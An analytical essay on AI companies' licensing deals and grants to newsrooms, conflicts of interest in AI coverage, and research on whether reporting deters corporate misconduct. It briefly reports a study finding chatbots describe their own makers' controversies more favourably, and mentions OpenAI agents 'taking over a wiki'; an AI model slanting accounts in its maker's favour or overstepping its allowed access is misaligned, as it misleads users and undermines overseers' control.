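Axios, an American news company known for short newsletters, has explained its deal more fully than most. In January 2025 OpenAI made a three-year agreement to fund Axios's expansion into Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. According to Axios (2025), ChatGPT can use Axios stories in its answers, with attribution and links. OpenAI can also train its models on Axios's free articles, and the two companies added nine more newsletters in 2026, as CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) reports.

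Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, gave expansion as the reason. In *Axios, OpenAI go big in local* (VandeHei, 2025), he set a goal of 100 or more cities and wrote that AI would help produce, distribute and sell the journalism but would not do the reporting. Asked about OpenAI's motives, he told CJR, "They need some wins."

Axios's contract with OpenAI has no clause on editorial independence. VandeHei told CJR that both sides took it for granted. TBPN therefore has more written protection from its owner than Axios has from OpenAI. Neither Axios nor OpenAI would disclose how much OpenAI pays or whether the deal prevents Axios from suing OpenAI.

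Losing OpenAI's funding would probably hurt Axios. Axios expected to be in 43 cities by the end of 2026, and OpenAI had agreed to pay the start-up costs of 13 newsletters. Its local business as a whole was not yet profitable, and it had laid off a tenth of its staff a few months before the deal.

CJR found that Axios mentions its deal with OpenAI only in stories about media deals, and not in most of its stories about the company. VandeHei argued that readers can decide for themselves whether the coverage favours OpenAI, but they can't take the payments into account if they don't know about them.

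However, there is good evidence that Axios still publishes damaging stories about OpenAI. It has covered the allegations about ChatGPT and teenage suicides, and its local reporters in cities where OpenAI helped pay for the newsletter have covered fights over data centres. In November 2026, nearly two years into the deal, it published Mills's report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' unreleased models.

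Other publishers have also scrutinised AI companies with which they have licensing deals. Reuters signed a multiyear deal with Meta in 2024, and in August 2025 it exposed Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children. *The Wall Street Journal* reported OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers more than two years after its owner signed a deal with OpenAI. Staff have also criticised the deals. A writer at *The Atlantic* called his employer's agreement with OpenAI a "devil's bargain", according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*.

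These examples show that a licence does not necessarily stop a newsroom from reporting critically on the company paying for it. They do not rule out a smaller effect, because outsiders cannot count the stories that an editor quietly decided not to pursue.

Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a coalition that represents more than 3,000 newsrooms, told CJR about a different problem. A direct deal helps only the publisher that signs it and leaves the others with fewer allies if they want to bargain or sue. An AI company can therefore weaken publishers' collective position without influencing any articles.

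### Publishers that sue

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023. Press Gazette counts around a dozen claims against OpenAI since then and around six against Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. USA Today Co. and CNN are also suing AI companies. Some publishers, including the *Times*, have both sued AI companies and signed licensing deals.

The *Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI also gives it a financial interest to declare whenever it covers the company, because it could win damages and a valuable precedent. Its story about Adam Raine appeared while the case was in progress. The account of his death rests on his own conversations with ChatGPT, so the lawsuit is no reason to doubt it. Caution is more warranted on matters of judgement, such as how prominently the paper covers a minor fault in one of OpenAI's products.

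Publishers that have neither signed deals with AI companies nor sued them still compete with chatbots for readers. In the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options*, only a third of users said they consistently click through to the sources of AI-generated search answers, and 28 per cent said they rarely or never do. When readers stop at the summary, the publisher loses the chance to sell them a subscription or show them an advert. Almost every news organisation therefore has some commercial reason to dislike AI companies, including the organisations that take their money. That money creates an opposing interest, but the two do not necessarily cancel out.

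Journalists have personal interests too, and can disclose them briefly. Casey Newton, who presents an AI podcast for NPR, opened an episode after the November 2026 elections by reminding listeners that his fiancé works for Anthropic (NPR, 2026). A publisher could disclose a licence or a lawsuit as briefly.

### When a chatbot delivers the news

A display licence also creates a problem that an independent newsroom cannot solve alone. If a reader asks a chatbot about a scandal at the company that made it, that company's software determines how the reporting is summarised.

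For *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), researchers selected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models made by those companies to discuss them, using 25 different forms of request. They scored how positive each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to discuss their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies' models did.

The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small, and the test cannot show whether any company intended it. Even so, a publisher that licenses an investigation of OpenAI to OpenAI has reason to check how ChatGPT describes the investigation.

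### Reporters paid by AI's critics

OpenAI has complained of a bias in the other direction. A reporter on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism wrote the NBC News story about OpenAI's subpoenas to critics. One of Tarbell's funders is the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the risks of AI and was mentioned in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), a report for the news site Semafor, revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the story.

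OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the connection from the start. But according to Tani, the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. OpenAI's chief strategy officer had publicly defended the subpoenas, so there was no doubt that they existed.

Tarbell has also supported reporting at Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*. Its executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor that Tarbell keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work, and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors.

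Some of the fellows' stories support this account. Tani found some that were positive about AI and others that criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic is stronger evidence because another of Tarbell's funders, the foundation Coefficient Giving, has ties to that company.

A firewall keeps funders out of individual stories, but they have already influenced the choice of subject. An editor who gets a reporter covering AI at little or no cost will probably publish more about AI than she would if she had to choose between that reporter and one who covers hospitals. Early-career fellows may also guess what their funders want to read. Tani thought the fellows had done legitimate, newsworthy work, but advised editors to think twice about accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view.

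Tani's own outlet, Semafor, had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. When Tani asked a leading expert on media ethics for an opinion, the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### OpenAI's grants to newsrooms

Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, writes in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) that OpenAI gives more money to American journalism than any other company. He puts its cash grants to US newsrooms at $25 million over the past few years. Much of this passed through two intermediaries, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, and Tofel discloses that both are occasional clients of his.

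In July 2026 OpenAI renewed a $5 million commitment to the American Journalism Project, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). The project helps local newsrooms use AI for tasks such as fundraising, data analysis and translation. The Lenfest programme gives grants, engineering support and AI credits to large city newspapers, including *The Philadelphia Inquirer* and *The Seattle Times*.

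The questions that OpenAI raised about Tarbell apply equally to its own programmes:

| | Tarbell fellowships | Programmes that OpenAI funds |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | The Future of Life Institute, Coefficient Giving and others | OpenAI |
| Funder's interest | Concern about the risks of AI | Sales of AI, and a good reputation with the public and regulators |
| What it pays for | Early-career reporters who cover AI | Mainly tools, engineering and business support |
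| Who controls the stories | Editors at the host newsroom | Editors at the newsroom that receives the grant |
| What readers need to know | The names of Tarbell's funders | That the money came from OpenAI, even if an intermediary paid it |

Tarbell pays for reporters on one subject, so its money affects what a newsroom covers more directly than OpenAI's does. OpenAI's money creates a more direct conflict of interest, because many stories are about the company. The standard OpenAI applied to NBC would require any newsroom with an OpenAI grant to disclose it when reporting on the company.

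Tofel does not object to corporate donations in general, and he has often seen editors stay independent of funders. But he worries that temptation grows with the size of the grants. He also expects the money to stop. Facebook was a major funder of news until it lost interest, and it later restricted the flow of news to its users. OpenAI could end its grants without noticing the saving. Tofel estimates that OpenAI spent about as much trying to influence a single congressional primary in Manhattan as it had given newsrooms through Lenfest over several years.

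He therefore advises recipients to leave the grants out of their long-term plans and to put a comparable effort into investigating AI companies. A newsroom that relied on a grant to hire staff will find it hard to leave the money out of its plans, especially when its other income is falling.

### What studies of AI coverage have found

Industry strongly influenced AI coverage before the current deals existed. In 2018, researchers at Oxford examined eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60 per cent of the articles focused on new products, announcements and other industry initiatives. Industry also supplied more of the sources than any other group, according to the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*.

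OpenAI did not sign its first news licence, with the Associated Press, until July 2023. Google and Facebook were already funding journalism programmes by 2018, but a simpler explanation for the pattern is that product launches are quick to cover, because they come with a press release and an executive available for interview.

More recent work describes a warier press. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American newspapers, found that coverage was generally cautious and emphasised everyday uses and present effects over speculation. Stories were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. Outside experts may make coverage more critical, or reporters may call fewer people for a short item about a new product, which would have been positive anyway.

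*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) covers much more material, with 12,924 articles from 12 news sources. It identifies a "cautionary bias" in North American coverage compared with other parts of the world. Any softening effect of licences and grants has therefore not been enough to make American coverage friendly. The comparison doesn't prove that American reporters are unfair, since most of the leading AI companies are American and their failures are local news.

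### Whether a deal has changed coverage

No published study appears to show whether a purchase, licence or grant from an AI company has changed an outlet's coverage. The studies above measured the tone and sources of AI coverage, but did not compare outlets before and after such deals.

A researcher could make that comparison. Suppose that 40 per cent of a newspaper's stories about OpenAI are critical before it signs a licence and 30 per cent afterwards. Over the same period, the share at similar newspapers without a deal falls from 40 to 34 per cent. The estimated effect of the deal is the difference between the two changes:

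(30 − 40) − (34 − 40) = −4 percentage points

With 100 stories in each of the four groups, chance alone could move this estimate by about 19 points in either direction, so the researcher would learn almost nothing from it. To reduce the margin to four points, she would need about 2,200 stories in each group, or 8,800 in total, and all of them would have to be about OpenAI. Many earlier studies were far smaller. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes two German studies, one of which used 2,240 articles about AI in general and the other 178.

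Choosing newspapers for comparison would also be difficult. Publishers decide whether to sign, and those that do may already be poorer or more enthusiastic about AI. Research cited in the same review also found that left-leaning papers emphasise fairness and inequality, while centre-right ones emphasise competitiveness. One solution is to compare each newspaper's coverage of its partner with its coverage of the partner's rivals. If a newspaper that signed with OpenAI became gentler towards it but not towards Google or Anthropic, a general change of mood in the newsroom would not explain the difference.

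Even a large sample of articles would omit the stories that editors never assigned. To find those, a researcher would have to ask the editors, as in the survey of newspaper chains that Baker cited. She would also need to know when each deal began and how much it was worth, but publishers such as Axios have agreed to keep those details confidential.

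## What happens to companies when reporters leave: newspaper closures and fraud studies

The successes people usually cite to argue that journalism works, from Watergate to the Facebook Files, were chosen because something followed them. Suppose reporters investigate 200 companies, and 20 of them reform within a year. A book about great investigations will describe only those 20. If one in ten similar companies that reporters ignored also reformed that year, the reporting made no difference, but readers of the book couldn't tell.

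The list also misses wrongdoing that journalism prevented. If a factory manager decides against dumping waste because the local paper might find out, there is no scandal to write about. Counting famous stories can therefore make journalism look either more or less powerful than it is. To avoid both errors, researchers have compared large numbers of companies, including many that no reporter had exposed.

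### Two towns and one newspaper

American newspaper circulation has fallen by more than half since 1990, according to George Mason University (2024), and many papers have closed. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) uses these closures to test whether the local press restrains corporate misconduct.

As in the comparison of newspapers with and without AI licences, the researchers had to set the change after a closure against the change in places that kept their newspapers. In an invented example, two towns in the same state have ten factories each. The first town's newspaper closes. Its factories had 10 violations in the three years before the closure and have 16 in the three years after. In the second town, which keeps its newspaper, violations rise from 12 to 15 over the same period. The estimated effect of the closure is:

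(16 − 10) − (15 − 12) = 3 violations

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the closure, violations in the two towns would have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if, for instance, the first town's economy was collapsing. The newspaper might then have closed because it lost advertising, while the factories neglected safety because they lost sales, and researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the accidents to the closure.

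Heese and colleagues took their data on violations from Violation Tracker, a database in which the research group Good Jobs First collects federal penalties of $5,000 or more. Their sample contains 26,450 violations between 2000 and 2017 at 10,647 facilities, such as factories, shops and mines, belonging to 1,383 listed companies. More than half of the violations concerned workplace safety. They identified 33 closures of daily newspapers, which affected 1,357 of the facilities, and followed each affected facility for three years before and after the closure.

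After a newspaper closed, penalties at local facilities rose by 15.2 per cent and violations by 1.1 per cent. These estimates are imprecise, and the margin of error for penalties runs from about 2 to 28 per cent.

The gap between the two figures is also misleading. In a typical year at least nine in ten facilities had no violation, and a percentage rise from zero is meaningless. The researchers therefore added one to every figure and took logarithms, which makes a change from no fine to a $15,000 fine count for far more than a change from no violations to one. A rough conversion puts both results on the same scale. If each extra offence was a single violation with a typical fine of about $15,000, then:

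- from the violations estimate, 0.0106 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.015
- from the penalties estimate, 0.1519 ÷ ln 15,001 ≈ 0.016

Both results then mean that about 1.5 more facilities in every 100 broke the rules each year. Only 5 to 10 in every 100 did so in an ordinary year, so this would be a rise of 15 to 30 per cent, much more than the 1.1 per cent suggests. The paper infers that the closures led to violations with higher penalties, but an increase in ordinary violations would fit the numbers equally well.

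### Was it the newspaper or the town?

A third of the 33 closures happened in 2008 and 2009, during a severe recession, so local economic decline is a serious alternative explanation. Heese and colleagues adjusted for each county's unemployment and labour force, and compared facilities within the same state and year. They also ran several tests in which economic decline and the loss of a newspaper should produce different results.

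| Test | What local decline would predict | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Compare facilities of large and small companies | Similar rises at both | A rise concentrated at large companies, and at those that local papers had covered most |
| Compare counties with few and many newspapers | Similar rises in both | A rise concentrated where few other papers remained |
| Look at the years before the closure | Violations already rising | No significant difference from other facilities two or three years before |
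| Give each closure a random date, 1,000 times | A rise after the false dates too | No rise |

The first test is persuasive because a failing local economy should affect small companies at least as much as large ones, whereas a newspaper watches the large ones more closely. But the differences in the first row are only weakly statistically significant. The second row is ambiguous because the paper describes the key group in one place as counties with one newspaper and in another as counties with three or fewer.

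The paper calls the average effect with random dates "close to zero", but for violations it was almost as large as the effect estimated with the real dates, and in the opposite direction. The margin of error includes zero, so this may be chance, and the paper does not explain it.

Another test used the city-by-city spread of Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified adverts that took revenue from newspapers. A closure caused by Craigslist need not mean that the local economy was failing. Closures linked to Craigslist were also followed by more violations. However, its arrival raised the chance of a closure by less than half a percentage point, and the estimate for penalties was implausibly large, so this test adds little evidence.

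Violation Tracker records only the offences that regulators caught. If inspectors had become stricter after a newspaper closed, recorded violations would have risen without any change in companies' behaviour. The researchers found no significant change in the number of workplace safety inspections. They also found that the toxic releases 862 of the facilities reported to the Environmental Protection Agency rose by about 18 per cent after a closure. The main estimate may even be too low, because if a newspaper had been helping regulators find offences, more would go undetected after it closed.

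Together, the tests make the newspaper closures a more likely cause than the local economy, though 33 closures is a small sample. The study is also the best available evidence that scrutiny can deter misconduct that no reporter has investigated. It compares places with and without a newspaper, so it captures offences that managers avoided as well as those that reporters exposed. But the researchers did not measure how many investigations each paper had published, so routine coverage of accidents and court cases may have deterred managers just as much. They also note that some companies may have moved their misconduct to places without a newspaper, in which case the national total would have risen by less than the local figures imply.

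Research on government has reached similar conclusions. Heese and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Gao, Lee and Murphy that local governments paid more to borrow after a newspaper closed. George Mason University describes a study by Brad Greenwood and Ted Matherly in which political corruption increased after local papers closed. Both studies make the finding about companies more plausible, though neither replicates it. *The Crisis in Local Newspapers and Organizational Wrongdoing*, an article in *Organization Science*, considers how social ties within a community affect misconduct by organisations.

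### Who exposes corporate fraud

Studies of newspaper closures measure what newspapers prevent. Other researchers have started with known frauds and worked out who exposed them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news items on each case to find out who started the chain of events that brought it to light.

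In 64 of the cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem, often after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17 per cent, and the press and industry regulators exposed 13 per cent each. Auditors exposed about 10 per cent and the SEC, the American financial regulator, only 7 per cent. Giving more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements raises the press's share to 24 per cent.

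The press therefore exposed more frauds than the SEC, although exposing fraud is part of the SEC's job. The 13 per cent understates how often frauds became public through newspapers, because the researchers counted the press only when reporters had dug up the story without crediting a source. They would have credited the Facebook Files to Frances Haugen, not to *The Wall Street Journal*. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, they credited the *Journal*'s Texas edition instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower.

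Miller's *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (2006) examined 263 SEC enforcement cases from 1987 to 2002, according to CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007). In 75 of them, or 29 per cent, the press alleged the fraud before the SEC or the company announced anything. Most of those stories repeated what analysts or lawsuits had already claimed. Reporters established something new in just over 10 per cent of all the cases, close to the share Dyck and colleagues found with a different sample.

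Share prices fell by an average of 12.6 per cent when reporters revealed new information, but hardly moved when they repeated allegations that were already public.

Both studies have the same weakness as a list of famous stories, though to a lesser degree. They include frauds that the press missed but not frauds that nobody caught, so they can't show what share of all fraud reporters expose. Some frauds may also be in Miller's sample only because a newspaper prompted the SEC to investigate. According to CJR, an SEC official said in the early 1990s that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press.

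A study of stock options comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. In the mid-2000s, the *Journal* reported that companies had backdated options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower, to give executives a hidden gain. *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) summarises the study, which compared the companies the *Journal* named with others whose records looked just as suspicious. The named companies were more likely to be sued. Among them, those the newspaper discussed in detail were more likely to be sued than those it mentioned briefly, apparently because the detailed articles gave lawyers new information.

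This is good evidence that reporting can cause legal action, since the companies in the two groups were about equally likely to have done wrong. The resulting accountability can also be uneven, since some companies probably avoided lawsuits because no reporter had named them.

### When coverage changes conduct

A lawsuit does not necessarily make a company behave better. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales looked at conduct directly in a 2008 study of Russian companies between 1999 and 2002, when some treated their outside shareholders badly. Zingales explains in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* that they asked whether hedge funds could increase press coverage of a company, and whether that coverage had any effect. According to Heese and colleagues' summary, negative coverage in the British and American press led to improvements by putting pressure on the companies and Russian regulators.

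The Russian companies had reason to care what foreign newspapers printed if they wanted foreign investors. Regulators also contributed to the result, which suggests that coverage works partly by prompting people with formal power to act. The fund's role complicates the finding because an investor who promotes a story expects to profit from it. Reporters may therefore cover the abuses that cost investors money and neglect those that harm workers or customers.

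Press coverage does not always change what companies do. Heese and colleagues also cite a study by Core, Guay and Larcker, who found that American companies did not change executive pay in response to coverage. High pay is usually legal and already public, so regulators have nothing to enforce after a critical article, and shareholders learn little from it that they could not have looked up.

### Officials who act before the public is angry

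*The Journalism of Outrage* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1992) found that investigative reporters and officials often worked together to put a reform on the agenda. This differs from the usual account, in which a story makes the public angry and the public then makes politicians act. The book traces six American investigations, on subjects such as dialysis and home health care, from their origins to their consequences, and also draws on interviews with more than 800 investigative journalists.

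For several of these studies, journalists told the researchers about forthcoming stories so that the researchers could interview people before and after publication. In one such study, *Media and agenda setting*, Cook, Tyler and colleagues found that a news report made the public and policymakers consider its subject more important, but the change in public opinion did not seem to have led to later events. In *The impact of investigative reporting on public opinion and policymaking*, Protess, Cook and colleagues (1987) found that a story about toxic waste influenced policymakers but had little effect on the general public.

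A reporter usually has to call the responsible agency for comment before publication, so officials learn about the story in advance. An official who has wanted a reform for years can prepare it and announce it when the story appears. The official gets publicity for the proposal, and the reporter can write that the story produced a result.

Cooperation of this kind makes it harder to tell what caused a reform. If an official supplied the documents, she may have already wanted the reform, and the newspaper may only have given her a better moment to act. Cooperation also creates a risk of capture, because a reporter who depends on an agency for documents and quick results may hesitate to investigate it.

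### Does exposure still shame anyone?

Exposure can still make a company act. In 2025 Meta deleted its rule permitting romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about it, before the public had seen the story. This contradicts a common recent complaint that exposure no longer shames anyone into acting because politicians and executives have learned to wait until the outrage passes. Exposure may work less often than it used to, but testing this would require comparable data over several decades. Miller's data and the Russian study end in 2002, Dyck and colleagues' sample ends in 2004, and Heese and colleagues' ends in 2017.

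Reporting can work without embarrassing executives if it reaches someone who can use the information. The complaint overlooks this because it also assumes that reporting works mainly through shame. In the option cases, lawyers used the newspaper's information to sue. In Miller's study, investors sold their shares. In the toxic waste study, policymakers responded although most of the public did not. The Objective's *How does a story go from 'spreading awareness' to making concrete change?* similarly advises journalists to ask who needs to know about a problem and what those people could do about it.

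### Who pays and who benefits

In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the economist James Hamilton explained why newspapers don't do more investigative reporting, despite the harm it prevents. A newsroom bears the full cost of an investigation, while most of the benefit goes to people who pay the newsroom nothing.

Suppose an investigation costs a newspaper $200,000 and leads a state to repair a failing inspection service, which saves residents $5 million in medical bills and lost wages. The story brings in $40,000 from new subscribers. The residents gain 25 times what the investigation cost, but the newspaper loses $160,000. It can't charge for most of the benefit, because the inspections also protect people who never read the story, and rival outlets can repeat the findings within minutes. People who avoid an injury won't know that the story helped them. An editor with a budget to balance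 will therefore commission fewer investigations than would be best for society.

Nieman Reports applies similar reasoning to the closures, arguing that losing a newspaper already harms residents through pollution and higher government costs. The size of that harm is very uncertain. Heese and colleagues estimate the extra penalties at about $1.2 million for an average closure, but they calculated this by applying their 15.2 per cent increase to an average annual penalty of nearly $200,000 per facility. A few enormous cases pull that average far above the typical fine of about $15,000. Fines also don't measure harm, since a company may pay a small fine for an accident that disables a worker for life.

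Individual reporters do gain some of the benefit. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had exposed frauds with 154 who held similar posts at the same publications. Within a year, 18 per cent of the journalists who had exposed frauds were promoted and none were demoted. In the comparison group, 10 per cent were promoted and 12 per cent were demoted. The researchers caution that the sample is small. They also argue that this reward exists only for very large frauds at famous companies, so they do not expect the press to monitor smaller companies effectively.

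Reporters can build careers on exposing fraud, but employees who expose it usually fare much worse. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

### What transfers to AI laboratories

These studies apply most directly to AI companies' data centres. A local newspaper is well placed to watch a data centre because it is a local facility that needs permits, uses water and employs people who can get hurt. As more papers close, researchers could apply Heese and colleagues' method to data centres. The results would not show how a company trains and tests its models, which usually happens out of local reporters' sight.

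Some of the findings on fraud probably apply to AI companies too. The press was relatively good at exposing large frauds at famous companies, and the leading AI laboratories are famous. Employees exposed more frauds than any other group in Dyck and colleagues' sample, which suggests that contracts restricting what AI staff can say would seriously weaken outside scrutiny. But a skipped safety test may never show up in a company's accounts or bankruptcy, as a fraud eventually does.

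The statistical methods are harder to apply to AI companies. Heese and colleagues studied more than 10,000 facilities, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. The same national reporters cover all of them, so a newspaper's closure doesn't remove scrutiny from one company and leave it on another. Miller could measure investors' reactions from share prices, but privately held companies have no daily share price. AI also has no equivalent of Violation Tracker, partly because much of what reporters have exposed, such as OpenAI's agents taking over a wiki, probably broke no specific rule.

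A comparable study of AI companies would need at least four kinds of data:

- a record of incidents that includes those no reporter found, under a definition the companies do not control;
- the number of conversations or agent tasks behind those incidents, so that researchers can compare rates and not merely identify the most popular product;
- the dates on which the company learned of each incident, a reporter first asked about it and the company made a change;
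- differences in press attention that have nothing to do with how the companies behave.

Neither the reports that California's SB 53 requires nor those that OpenAI publishes voluntarily would fully provide the first item, and the companies hold most of the data for the second and third.

The last item is the hardest to obtain because reporters do not choose their targets at random. If they investigate the worst companies, those companies may look worse than others afterwards even if the reporting helped. A group of newsrooms could solve this by choosing targets at random. For example, it could list 200 companion chatbots, test a random 100 for harmful replies to teenagers, and publish the results with the companies' names. Six months later, it would test all 200. If the named chatbots had improved more than the others, the publicity would be the likely reason.

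Even this experiment could underestimate the effect, because companies in the untested half might read the stories and fix their products too. It would also work only for products that many companies make. With only four or five leading laboratories, random assignment would show very little, so researchers would have to rely on dated records of what each company knew and when it changed its practices.
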